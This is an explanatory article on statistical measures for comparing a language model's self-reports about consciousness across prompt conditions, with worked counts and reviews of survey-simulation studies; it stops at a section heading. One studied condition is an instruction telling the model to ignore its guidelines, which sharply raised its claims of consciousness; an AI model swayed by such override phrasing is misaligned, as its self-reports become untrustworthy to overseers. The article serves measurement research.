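# Measuring how a language model's answers about itself shift between conditions

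## What is compared when a model is asked the same thing in two ways

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, readily answer questions about themselves, such as whether they are conscious, what they prefer, and whether they fear being switched off. These answers are called self-reports. Some organisations now record them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has committed to interviewing each model before retiring it and writing down its stated preferences. But the same model can give opposite answers depending on how someone asks the question.

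To measure that dependence, a researcher chooses two fixed ways of asking the question and collects many answers under each. Each way of asking, called a condition, includes everything the model receives: the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the wording, the answer format, and the framing, which the researcher deliberately changes to see whether the answers change. The researcher can then compare the two sets of answers using several statistical measures. These measures describe a shift in what the model says but don't show whether any of it is true.

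### Four prompts, twenty-five answers each

In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) asked questions about consciousness to OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and intermediate versions. The counts below come from a version with about one billion parameters, far fewer than a commercial assistant has. This version is instruction-tuned, meaning its developers trained it further to reply as an assistant. Šekrst sampled 25 replies to each prompt and sorted them by content.

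| Prompt | Wording | Assert | Deny | Hedge | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Are you conscious? | 2 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| B | The same question, with a request for one word and no hedging | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| C | An instruction to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly whether it is conscious | 19 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| D | A researcher claims you have experiences. Is the researcher right? | 0 | 22 | 2 | 1 |

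B differs from A only in the answer format it specifies. C adds an instruction that hints at a suppressed answer. D introduces a third party and replaces "conscious" with "have experiences", so a strict reader could object that it is a different question.

### Why one answer per condition shows little

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. If it picks "Yes" when "No" was more likely, the rest of the reply follows from "Yes". Each condition therefore has an answer distribution, which gives the probability of each possible answer, and any single reply is one draw from it.

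If the shares in the table were the exact probabilities, one reply to A and one reply to B would fall into different categories 42 percent of the time. But two replies to B would differ from each other 51 percent of the time, because the answers to B are so divided. Someone who asked A and B once each and saw a denial turn into an assertion would therefore have learned very little. Single replies can also hide a difference. The shares for A and C are nearly reversed, but one reply to each would still match 28 percent of the time.

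Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers for *Beyond One Output*, and one complained that a single output from one model could just as well have come from another. They also cite earlier work in which people adjusting a prompt kept or abandoned it based on a single reply.

Repeating each condition makes it possible to separate the effect of changing the prompt from the ordinary variation between replies. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), models gave advice on choices whose odds the prompt described either as gains or as losses, and the experimenters generated three replies to each version. In the conversational form of the test, replies to the same version disagreed in 7.12 percent of comparisons, and replies to different versions disagreed in 34.32 percent. The same calculation for A and B gives 33 percent within a prompt, averaged over the two, and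 42 percent across them, a much narrower gap.

Published studies still often rely on a single answer to each question. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that gave language models survey questions, mostly about values and politics. Seven of them drew one answer per question, three more took only the model's most probable reply, and four drew a hundred answers per question.

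### The true distribution and the observed shares

Sampled replies only estimate a model's answer distribution. Under prompt A, 23 of 25 replies (92 percent) were denials, but another 25 would probably have given a slightly different share. Šekrst reports 95 percent Wilson intervals, which work well with small counts, of 75.0 to 97.8 percent for denials under A and 56.6 to 88.5 percent for assertions under C. These intervals are wide, but A and C still differ clearly, because a denial share of at least 75 percent under A leaves at most 25 percent for assertions, compared with at least 56.6 percent under C.

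Two batches of 25 replies to the same prompt rarely match exactly, so every measure of difference has a noise floor, which is its typical size when nothing has changed.

### Drawing the answers

The intervals above assume that the 25 replies are independent draws from one distribution. The counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes, and the usual tests apply. Asking 25 times within one conversation breaks this assumption, because each reply becomes part of the text that the model continues. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) isolates this effect with pairs of yes-or-no questions about the same subject. The experimenters write the model's first answer themselves, Yes in one conversation and No in another, and check that the two conversations differ only in that token. Any difference in the response to the second question must therefore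 come from that token.

Repeats therefore belong in fresh conversations that contain only the condition. A researcher can still run a long questionnaire inside one conversation if they treat the whole conversation as the unit, as does Libovický, who likens each session to one human respondent.

The temperature setting controls how much the draws vary by sharpening or flattening the token probabilities before each random choice. At temperature T, the odds between two tokens are their original odds raised to the power 1/T. Odds of 3 to 1 stay the same at temperature 1, but become about 4 to 1 at 0.8 (the value Šekrst used) and 9 to 1 at 0.5. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

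Repeated answers at temperature 0 should be identical, and they nearly are. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The article traces the variation to server load. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds rounded numbers. The resulting small differences occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model produces. This has little chance to happen in a one-word answer. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that the share of distinct outputs at temperature 0 was about 24 percent for gpt-4o-mini and 9 percent for llama3.1-8b, while almost every run at 0.7 gave a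 new text. Those figures count differences in wording, so two denials count as distinct if they are phrased differently.

So 25 samples at temperature 0 amount to roughly one sample. They can also hide a real shift. Denial is the most common answer to both A and B, so at temperature 0 both prompts would probably produce only denials, and the rise in assertions from 8 to 36 percent would disappear. Libovický found a similar distortion in survey answers. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and its replies were sampled randomly, its average answers were about as close to Americans' answers as those of other Western populations are (a mean squared difference of 0.022). With greedy decoding, the difference was 0.188, larger than the one between Americans and Iranians.

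Users of recent commercial models often cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit the setting. For an earlier model in the series, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page permits only a value of 1.0 or no value, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it at all. The provider's settings then determine how much the answers vary, which does not harm a comparison as long as the settings are the same in both conditions.

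A researcher with access to the token probabilities can sometimes read them directly instead of sampling answers. For a one-token answer, they give the distribution itself, with no sampling error. *Written Once, Read Differently* measures log-odds this way, taking the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of Yes to the probability of No, which is zero when the two are equally likely. The probabilities still vary slightly with hardware and batch size, though *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds this effect weakest for probabilities near 0 or 1.

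The method works only in a narrow range of cases. Šekrst's model typically answered prompt A with a sentence beginning "As an AI language model", and the probability of "As" is a poor guide to the verdict that follows. When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of its final "Yes" depends on reasoning text that is itself sampled at random. Token probabilities are also becoming harder to get. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support them, although one user still got some from GPT-5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests that supply the opening of its reply, so researchers cannot use that technique to steer it straight to the Yes or No.

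### Turning replies into categories

Someone has to sort replies longer than a single word into categories before counting them. Reif and colleagues point out that free text has no agreed units of variation. One of their interviewees wondered whether stories with different plots count as similar if they all feature a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. Self-reports are easier to sort because the question suggests the categories.

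Šekrst labelled replies by keyword, checking first for hedges ("perhaps", "I'm not sure"), then denials ("no", "I am not"), then assertions ("yes", "I feel"), then deflections ("what do you think"). The first match determined the label, and replies that matched nothing were labelled "other". Prompts A to D produced no deflections. Anyone can rerun such a rule and get the same labels, but it makes mistakes that a human reader would not, such as counting "No doubt about it, yes" as a denial.

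Small choices in the rule have a surprisingly large effect. An earlier version of Šekrst's script applied the keywords only to the first sentence of most replies. Applying them to the whole stored reply reproduced between 91.4 and 92.3 percent of the old labels for the instruction-tuned model and its two immediate predecessors. About 8 percent of the labels therefore changed while the replies stayed the same, which is as large as the entire share of assertions under prompt A.

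Errors can create a false shift if they fall mostly on one condition, while those that fall equally on both may blur the comparison. Some of Šekrst's other prompts quoted a sentence such as "I am conscious" and had the model complete a statement about what had generated that sentence. The keyword rule counted 72 of the 250 replies as assertions. Šekrst read those 72 and found that they all only repeated the quoted sentence before discussing its source.

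Refusals and off-format replies also need a rule, because dropping them can hide a shift between conditions. If one condition produces 40 assertions and 60 denials, and another produces 20 assertions, 30 denials and 50 refusals, both show 40 percent assertions once refusals are dropped, even though half the answers in the second condition are refusals. Šekrst keeps unmatched and empty replies as "other". Libovický instead removed or reworded questions that models were likely to refuse, including those about personal experience. That is reasonable in a study of social values, but in a study of self-reports it would remove much of what is being studied.

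Another option is to prevent off-format replies. Šekrst describes a study by Plisiecki and colleagues in which models without assistant training could output only the numbers on the rating scale. This produces a usable answer to every question, but the researcher never sees what the model would have written without the restriction.

Anthropic's safety classifiers can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.2, and developers can choose to have declined requests rerun automatically on a different model. The answers under one condition may then come from two models. A low limit on reply length can also produce blank answers, because the model's reasoning counts towards the limit and may use it up before any answer appears.

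### Unordered categories and ordered scales

Assertion, denial, hedge and other are unordered categories, so the order of their columns in the table doesn't matter. Denial, hedge and assertion could be ranked, but "other" has no obvious place among them. Ratings from 1 to 7 form an ordered scale, on which a move from 6 to 7 is smaller than a move from 1 to 7. The steps are not necessarily equal in meaning, however, and a move from 3 to 4 may reflect a larger change of opinion than a move from 6 to 7.

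The same ratings can be treated as numbers or as unordered categories, and the choice affects the result. Libovický compared models with human populations using both the difference between average ratings and a measure that ignores the order of the options. Across models, languages and countries, the two measures correlated only moderately, at 0.47. The correlation was 0.83 for Mistral and 0.28 for LLaMA 3.

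The counts for prompts A to D can be compared in four ways. Total variation distance measures what share of the replies to A would have to change category to match those to B. Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much a single reply, shown without its prompt, would reveal about whether it came from A or C. Wasserstein distance treats denial, hedge and assertion as points on an ordered scale and measures how far the replies to D would have to move along it to match those to C. Chi-square and permutation tests assess whether a gap like 23 denials versus 15 could easily arise by chance if A and B had the same answer distribution.

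## Total variation distance as the share of answers that moved

Total variation distance is the easiest of the four measures to work out by hand. For each category, take the difference between its shares under the two conditions and ignore the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of answer x under the two conditions, and Σ sums over all answer categories. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two conditions have no answer in common. Swapping the conditions doesn't change the result.

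Between prompts A and B, assertions rose by 7 replies (from 2 to 9 of 25), denials fell by 8 (from 23 to 15) and "other" rose by 1. Those changes add up to 16, but this sum counts each moved reply twice, because a reply that leaves one category has to enter another. Half of 16 is 8, and 8 out of 25 is 0.32. The table shows how each share changes, in percentage points, when another prompt replaces A.

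| Prompt compared with A | Assert | Deny | Hedge | Other | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | +28 | −32 | 0 | +4 | 0.32 |
| C | +68 | −68 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 |
| D | −8 | −4 | +8 | +4 | 0.12 |

The measure is useful because its unit is a share of answers and it doesn't depend on any ranking of the categories, so even "other" counts in full. Sociologists use the same formula, which they call the index of dissimilarity, to study racial and occupational segregation. An encyclopedia entry, *dissimilarity, index of*, explains the result as the proportion of cases that would have to move to make two distributions the same. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* attributes the measure's popularity partly to such natural interpretations.

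### The fewest answers that would have to change

At most 17 of the 25 replies to A can be paired with a matching reply to B. Both assertions under A pair with two of the nine under B, and 15 of the 23 denials under A pair with the 15 under B. The 8 replies to A left over are all denials. To match B, seven of them would have to become assertions and one would have to become "other". The smallest share of answers that must change to turn one distribution into the other is therefore 8/25, or 0.32.

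Random pairing gives a larger figure, since a random reply to A differs from a random reply to B 42 percent of the time. Levin (2010) explains the gap in the lecture slides *Coupling*, using two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. If the coins land independently, their results differ with probability p + q − 2pq. Suppose instead that a single random number between 0 and 1 decides both results, and each coin shows heads if the number is below that coin's probability. The results then differ only when the number falls between p and q, which happens with probability |p − q|. This is the lowest probability of disagreement that any arrangement can give, and it equals the total variation distance.

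The minimum is more useful than the random-pairing figure for measuring a shift because it leaves out the variation within a condition. The total variation distance between B's distribution and itself is 0, no matter how much the answers to B vary.

"Moved" is only a figure of speech, though. Šekrst sampled every reply separately, so no reply to A became a reply to B.

### The largest gap for any set of answers

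Total variation distance is also the largest difference in probability that the two conditions give to any set of answers. For A and B, the set is just the denials, at 92 percent against 60. The comparison of A with D is less obvious, because no single category changes by more than 8 points. But assertions and denials together make up 100 percent of the replies to A and 88 percent of the replies to D, which gives the gap of 0.12. (Two batches of 25 replies to the same prompt can easily differ by that much too.)

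The set with the largest gap contains every category whose share fell. The shares add up to 1 under each condition, so the total lost by these categories equals the total gained by the rest, and each total is half of the sum in the formula. The total lost is also the share of answers left over after the best possible pairing, so the two interpretations always give the same number.

The distance therefore limits how much the share of any group of coded replies can differ between conditions. For example, the share of replies that give a clear verdict, or that say anything other than no, can differ by at most 12 points between A and D.

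With only two options, one share rises by exactly as much as the other falls, so Levin gets a distance of |p − q|, the change in either share. A and C have only two options, because all 50 replies were assertions or denials. Assertions rose from 8 to 76 percent, so the distance is 0.68. For a plain yes-or-no question, the distance adds no information to the change in the share of yes answers, and it omits whether that share rose or fell.

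The distance between two conditions is never more than the sum of their distances from a third. A and B are 0.32 apart and B and C are 0.40 apart, so A and C can be at most 0.72 apart. A researcher who has compared each of two framings with the same neutral question therefore has an upper limit on the distance between the two framings.

### Merging, splitting and dropping categories

The distance of 0.32 between A and B depends on sorting the replies into four categories. Merging "other" with the denials, into one category for every reply that doesn't assert consciousness, lowers the distance to 0.28. Merging assertions and denials instead, into one category for clear verdicts, lowers it to 0.04, because nearly all the movement was between those two.

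Merging two categories never raises the distance. It lowers the distance if one category gained and the other lost, because their changes partly or wholly cancel. If both moved in the same direction, the distance stays the same. For example, merging hedges with "other" leaves the distance between A and D at 0.12 because both rose.

Splitting a category can only raise the total variation distance or leave it unchanged. If every distinct text is its own category, the distance between two batches of replies to the same prompt could be almost 1, because longer sampled replies rarely repeat word for word.

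A researcher who chose the categories after seeing the counts could thus report 0.04, 0.28 or 0.32 from the same 50 replies and defend any of them. Researchers therefore have to set the coding scheme before collecting replies, and distances from two studies are comparable only if both use the same scheme.

Sorting mistakes act like partial merging if they are equally likely under both conditions. If a sorter mislabeled one assertion in ten as a denial and one denial in ten as an assertion, the distance between A and C would shrink, on average, from 0.68 to 0.54.

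Unlike merging replies, dropping them can raise the distance as well as lower it. If one condition produces 10 assertions and 90 refusals, and another produces 10 denials and 90 refusals, the distance is 0.10 with the refusals and 1 without them.

Pooling replies to different questions hides shifts in the same way as merging. If a framing makes a model more likely to claim preferences and less likely, by the same amount, to claim consciousness, the overall share of assertions doesn't change. It is safer to calculate a distance for each question and then average them.

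### Why recent studies use it

Studies that use language models to simulate opinion surveys average in this way, although they compare a model with people rather than one condition with another. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social and political values. They used total variation distance for the 18 questions whose options have no order, because it works for any list of categories. For the rest they used Wasserstein distance, which needs ordered options, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They note that total variation distance is the Wasserstein distance when all options are treated as equally far apart.

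*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the comparison of self-reports because it measures how far one model's answers shift between framings. The models chose between two options in moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts between social roles. Each model received a plain description and a version that kept the facts but changed the emphasis, for example by retelling the scenario in terms of security. The experimenters sampled answers to each version repeatedly and took the majority answer as the model's decision.

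The distance showed shifts that the majority decision missed. When the framing stressed a value, 11 to 18 percent of cases, depending on the model, kept the same majority decision despite a distance of at least 0.3, the experimenters' threshold for a large shift. A and B show the same pattern, with a distance of 0.32 and a majority of denials under both.

Hwang and colleagues also explain why they rejected three alternatives. Kullback–Leibler divergence, which uses the ratio between two shares, changes when the conditions swap places and fails when an answer appears under one condition but never under the other. That happens with A and D, where it would mean dividing D's 8 percent of hedges by A's zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both problems, but they find it too sensitive to small differences near zero and harder to interpret as an amount moved. They reject the square root of the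 summed squared differences because they say squaring plays down large shifts. This argument is weak, because squaring gives large changes more weight relative to small ones, and with two options the measure is a constant multiple of total variation distance.

Their paper is also inconsistent about the scale. The formula in the main text leaves out the halving, but a passage in the appendix includes it. A worked example in the appendix gives 0.30 for a change from 65/35 to 35/65, which is right only with the halving. But the reported distances for two of the three models have standard deviations above 0.6, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation cannot exceed 0.5. Those distances must therefore be on a scale from 0 to 2, where the threshold of 0.3 means a shift of 15 percentage points instead of 30. The highest average in the paper, 0.687 for a Qwen model,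 looks similar to the 0.68 between A and C, but with the halving it would be a total variation distance of only about 0.34.

### What the single figure leaves out

Total variation distance doesn't show which way the answers moved. C and D are similar distances from B (0.40 and 0.36), but assertions rise from 36 percent under B to 76 percent under C and fall to zero under D. This is a serious omission for self-reports, because a framing that makes a model claim consciousness has very different implications from one that makes it stop.

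Printing the signed change in each share next to the distance, as in the table above, shows which kinds of answer became more or less common. The distance is half the sum of these changes, ignoring their signs. In the table, C replaces denials with assertions, while D replaces a few of both with hedges and an unclassifiable reply.

Another problem with ratings is that total variation distance ignores how far they move. If a fifth of the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 move from 4, the distance is 0.2 whether they move to 5 or to 7. On a finer scale, even a tiny change can produce the maximum distance of 1, as when a model that always rated its wellbeing at 70 out of 100 now always rates it at 71. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* describes a random walk with a similar problem. The walk approaches an even spread, but its total variation distance from that spread never shrinks,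 because it can occupy only finitely many points at each step.

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can change a conclusion. Six models answered 59 economics questions as if they were American survey participants, with 100 free-text replies per question, and another language model sorted the replies into the survey's four options. For base models, which have had no training as assistants, the average total variation distance from real respondents was between 0.25 and 0.27. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.27, and the base models beat that baseline in only 11 of 21 comparisons. By Wasserstein distance they beat it in 20 of 21. The paper attributes the difference to near misses, answers close to the right option on the scale, which total variation distance counts the same as any other miss.

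Signed changes help somewhat here, because they show whether the answers that moved from 4 went to 5 or to 7. A reader can follow the changes across seven options, but with a hundred they need a measure that uses the order. The objection doesn't apply to categories such as assertion, denial and "other", which have no agreed order.

The measure also gives no extra weight to new answers. Hedges rose from 0 to 8 percent between A and D, which adds as much to the sum as a rise from 50 to 58 percent would. A researcher might care far more about the first change, especially if the new answer were a plea not to be switched off. But zero in a small sample is weak evidence that an answer never occurs. If the true share of hedges under A were 8 percent, a batch of 25 replies would still contain none about 12 percent of the time. A measure that gave new answers extra weight would therefore sometimes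 give it to answers that were missing from the first sample only by chance. Reporting the original shares along with the changes lets readers see that hedges went from none to two and decide how much weight to give that difference.

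## Jensen–Shannon divergence as how far an answer gives away the condition

Jensen–Shannon divergence is the average information, in bits, that one answer gives about the condition that produced it. It is 0 when both conditions have the same answer distribution and 1 when they have no answers in common. Unlike total variation distance, it gives extra weight to an answer that occurs under only one condition, because such an answer identifies the condition.

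The choice of measure matters for Šekrst's prompts. By total variation distance, B is much further from A than D is (0.32 against 0.12). By Jensen–Shannon divergence, B and D are almost equally far from A (0.114 and 0.100 bits).

### Comparing shares by their ratio

Jensen–Shannon divergence builds on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two shares by dividing them instead of subtracting them:

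D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

Assertions made up 76 percent of the replies to C and 8 percent of the replies to A, so an assertion is 9.5 times as likely under C. The base-2 logarithm of 9.5 is 3.25, so each assertion counts as 3.25 bits of evidence for C over A. A denial is more likely under A and counts as −1.94 bits. The average reply to C therefore gives 0.76 × 3.25 − 0.24 × 1.94 = 2.00 bits of evidence for C. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013) describes this quantity as the rate at which evidence builds up against the wrong distribution.

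The average reply to A gives only 1.52 bits of evidence for A over C, so the result depends on which condition comes first.

A bigger problem is that the share of hedges under A is zero, which makes the divergence of D from A infinite, however similar the other shares are. DeDeo and colleagues met this problem when they compared the words spoken in guilty and not-guilty trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They call a word that can occur in only one group a "magic word" and warn that sparse sampling can create such words by chance. Replacing each zero with a small number makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the number chosen. For D against A, the divergence grows by about 0.4 bits each time that number is made ten times smaller.

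### Comparing each condition with the average

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each condition with the average of the two:

M(x) = ½ (P(x) + Q(x))

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

An answer's share in the average is always at least half its share in either condition, so the ratio inside the logarithm never exceeds 2 and the logarithm never exceeds 1. Hedges have a share of 8 percent under D and 4 percent in the average of A and D, so their ratio is exactly 2. Swapping the conditions no longer changes the result.

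The average of A and B contains 22 percent assertions, 76 percent denials and 2 percent "other". The divergences from it are:

A: 0.08 log₂(0.08/0.22) + 0.92 log₂(0.92/0.76) = 0.137

B: 0.36 log₂(0.36/0.22) + 0.60 log₂(0.60/0.76) + 0.04 log₂(0.04/0.02) = 0.091

Their mean is 0.114 bits. The same steps give 0.383 bits for A and C and 0.100 bits for A and D.

Researchers usually cite Jianhua Lin's 1991 paper *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy* for this formula. Briët, Harremoës and Topsøe (2008), in *Properties of Classical and Quantum Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, trace it to earlier work by Wong and You.

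### Guessing the prompt from the reply

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between prompts A and C, then shows a reader the model's reply without the prompt. Before reading it, the reader has 1 bit of uncertainty about which prompt was used. If the reply is an assertion, there is about a 90 percent chance it came from C, which leaves 0.45 bits of uncertainty. If it is a denial, there is a 79 percent chance it came from A, which leaves 0.74 bits. Assertions make up 42 percent of all replies, so the average uncertainty left is 0.62 bits. A reply therefore removes 0.38 bits on average, which is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between A and C.

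In the game with A and D, one reply in ten identifies the prompt with certainty, because an assertion can only have come from A and a hedge or an "other" only from D. Each of these replies gives a full bit. The other nine are denials, which give almost no information because they are about equally common under both prompts. The average is therefore 0.10 bits.

With A and B, only the "other" reply identifies the condition with certainty, and it makes up 2 percent of the mixture. An assertion has an 82 percent probability of coming from B, and a denial has a 61 percent probability of coming from A. The table shows how much each kind of answer adds to the two measures.

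| Answer | A and B, total variation | A and B, bits | A and D, total variation | A and D, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assert | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Deny | 0.16 | 0.024 | 0.02 | 0.000 |
| Hedge | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.040 |
| Other | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| Total | 0.32 | 0.114 | 0.12 | 0.100 |

An answer that occurs under only one prompt adds the same amount to the divergence in bits as to the total variation distance. An answer that occurs under both adds less to the divergence, often far less, so the divergence can never be larger than the total variation distance. This is also why B, which moved 32 percent of the answers, and D, which moved 12 percent, have such similar divergences.

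The better measure of the reader's position depends on how many replies the reader sees. With one reply, a reader who always picks the likelier prompt is right 66 percent of the time for A and B and 56 percent for A and D. These success rates equal one half plus half the total variation distance. If the reader sees a series of replies to the same prompt, a conclusive one will probably turn up eventually, and D is no longer harder than B to tell from A. DeDeo and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya bound to put an upper limit on the error in this situation. If a fair coin decides the prompt, the chance of a wrong guess after n replies is at most ½ρⁿ, where ρ is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)) over all answers. If the observed shares were the true probabilities, 26 replies would be enough to guarantee an error rate below 5 percent for A and B, and 22 for A and D.

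### Bits, nats and the square root

The unit of the divergence depends on the base of the logarithm. Base 2 gives bits, and the divergence is at most 1. The natural logarithm gives nats, and the maximum is about 0.693, so the 0.383 bits between A and C become 0.265 nats.

The divergence also isn't a distance in the mathematical sense, because the divergence between A and C can be larger than the sum of the divergences between A and B and between B and C. Here, A and B are 0.114 bits apart and B and C are 0.130 bits apart, which adds up to 0.244, but A and C are 0.383 bits apart. With total variation distance, the value for A and C could not exceed the sum of the other two.

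Taking the square root solves this. The roots are 0.338 for A and B, 0.361 for B and C, and 0.619 for A and C, so the first two now add up to more than the third. Endres and Schindelin (2003) introduced a true distance of this kind in *A new metric for probability distributions*, and Briët and colleagues credit them with the proof. Briët and colleagues call the root the "transmission metric" because the divergence is the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information. Here the condition would be the message and the reply would be the received signal.

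The square root of the divergence is usually called the Jensen–Shannon distance, and the two are easy to confuse. SciPy, a widely used Python library, has a function that returns the distance, using natural logarithms unless the user chooses another base. For A and C, the distance is 0.515 by default and 0.619 in base 2, while the divergence is 0.265 nats or 0.383 bits. A reported value can't be compared with those in other papers unless the paper states the base and whether the value is the distance or the divergence.

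### The same rise from different starting shares

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) reports both measures for the same answers. It adapts Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity experiment, in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others agree on a wrong answer. In the new version, six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose a word to fill the blank in a sentence. Although the models were choosing words rather than reporting on themselves, a study of self-reports needs the same design, with repeated answers to one question under two conditions.

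Each question offered two main words and two fillers with a very different meaning. The model answered 100 times alone, each time in a new conversation. It then answered 100 times with a prompt that listed the answers of invented participants, all of whom gave the main word the model had chosen less often alone. The experimenters repeated this with one, two, five and ten participants, making 1,584 comparisons between answers alone and answers in a group.

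In 1,564 of these, total variation distance was within 0.02 of the change in the share of the participants' word. The models chose a filler in only 583 of 197,976 answers, so the questions effectively had two options, and the two measures match when there are two options. Many of the matches are also trivial, because in 180 of the 396 questions one of the main words was far in meaning from the model's usual answer and the participants hardly ever changed the model's choice.

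Jensen–Shannon divergence added information to the change in share because it also depends on where the share started. With one participant, GPT-6 Sol's choice of "anxiety" over "dread" rose from 0 to 22 percent, a divergence of 0.12 bits. In another sentence, its choice of "disconnection" over "isolation" also rose by 22 points, from 10 to 32 percent, but the divergence was only 0.06 bits. A rise from 39 to 61 percent would give about 0.035 bits. The first divergence was larger than the second because the model never chose "anxiety" when it was alone, so that answer gives away the participant's presence, while "disconnection" could have come from either phase.

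The effect also appears near 100 percent. When the choice was between "anxiety" and "unease", two participants raised the share of "unease" from 0 to 96 percent, a divergence of 0.88 bits, and five participants raised it to 100 percent, a divergence of 1 bit. The last four points added as much divergence as the 22-point rise for "anxiety".

In the 20 comparisons where total variation distance differed from the change in share by more than 0.02, the fillers also gained or lost answers. Two of these comparisons, both from GPT-6 Sol, had total variation distances of 0.08 and 0.21 but the same Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.03 bits. The two measures could therefore rank framings differently by effect size.

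### Whether rare answers deserve extra weight

This sensitivity is useful in studies of self-reports where a new kind of answer matters most. If a new framing raises the share of replies in which a model claims to suffer from 0 to 4 percent, the divergence is 0.020 bits, about 17 times the divergence for a rise from 50 to 54 percent. Total variation distance is 0.04 in both cases.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model's output changes when someone changes one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender. Yang, Levy and colleagues point out that the flip rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer changes, misses a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, because "yes" remains the more likely answer. Kullback–Leibler and Jensen–Shannon divergence both register the fall, but so does total variation distance, at 0.10. The example is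 a reason to use the probabilities instead of the final answer, but not a reason to prefer Jensen–Shannon divergence to other measures that compare distributions.

The extra weight is hardest to justify when samples are small. Suppose two batches of 25 replies are identical except that one denial in the second is replaced by a garbled reply, which the researcher files under "other". The divergence is 0.020 bits, slightly more than if assertions had risen from 12 to 16 in 25. One reply can matter just as much when an answer is missing from one condition. If one denial under A had been a hedge, the hedges' contribution to the divergence between A and D would have fallen from 0.040 bits to 0.005, while their contribution to total variation distance would only have halved. These examples support Hwang and colleagues' objection that the measure reacts too strongly to small differences near zero.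 Small samples also inflate the divergence on average.

Chi-square divergence reacts even more strongly than Jensen–Shannon divergence to changes in small percentages. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) used both in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* to compare models' predictions of how cybersecurity staff would answer a survey with the real percentages. Chi-square divergence squares each difference and divides it by the real share. A change from 1 to 5 percent counts about 25 times as much as a change from 50 to 54 under chi-square divergence, compared with about nine times as much under Jensen–Shannon divergence.

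The models looked closer to the humans under Jensen–Shannon divergence than under the other measure, and Giarimpampa and colleagues attribute this to the models giving rare options too large a share. That may be right, but they converted the two measures into agreement scores with different formulas, which could account for part of the gap. The human percentages also came from only 20 practitioners, so one person's answer could decide whether an option had a share of 0 or 5 percent.

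The formula also gives weight to an answer because it is rare, whatever its content. A plea not to be switched off and a reply in the wrong format add the same amount to the divergence if they are equally rare. In the comparison of A and B, counting the single "other" reply as a denial would lower the divergence from 0.114 to 0.088 bits, though nobody would call that reply the main effect of asking for one word.

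The extra weight is therefore most useful when a researcher wants to know whether replies reveal which condition they came from, and has enough replies to show that an answer missing from the sample is rare. If none of 25 replies is a hedge, the true share of hedges could still be as high as 11 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, compared with about 3 percent if none of 100 is. Like total variation distance, the divergence doesn't show which answers became more common, and it ignores the order of ratings.

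## Wasserstein distance for ratings on an ordered scale

Suppose everyone who takes a survey answers "A great deal" to a question whose options run down to "Not at all". One language model always answers "A fair amount", the next option, and another always answers "Not at all". Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence from the people's answers both equal 1, their maximum, for each model, because neither model ever gives the people's answer. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) used this example in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, where they compared models with American opinion polls. They instead chose Wasserstein distance, which measures how far along the scale a model's answers would have to move to match the people's.

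Later papers repeat the argument almost unchanged. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024), in *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, imagine people who always answer 1, one model that always answers 2, and another that always answers 10. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, apply the argument to ratings of how important God is in a person's life. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, apply it to personality ratings by models playing assigned characters. Those ratings differed by roughly half a point to one point on a five-point scale between prompts meant to be equivalent.

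The argument for using Wasserstein distance on ratings is strong, but computing it requires a distance between each pair of adjacent options, and the options themselves only have an order.

### Adding up the gaps between cumulative shares

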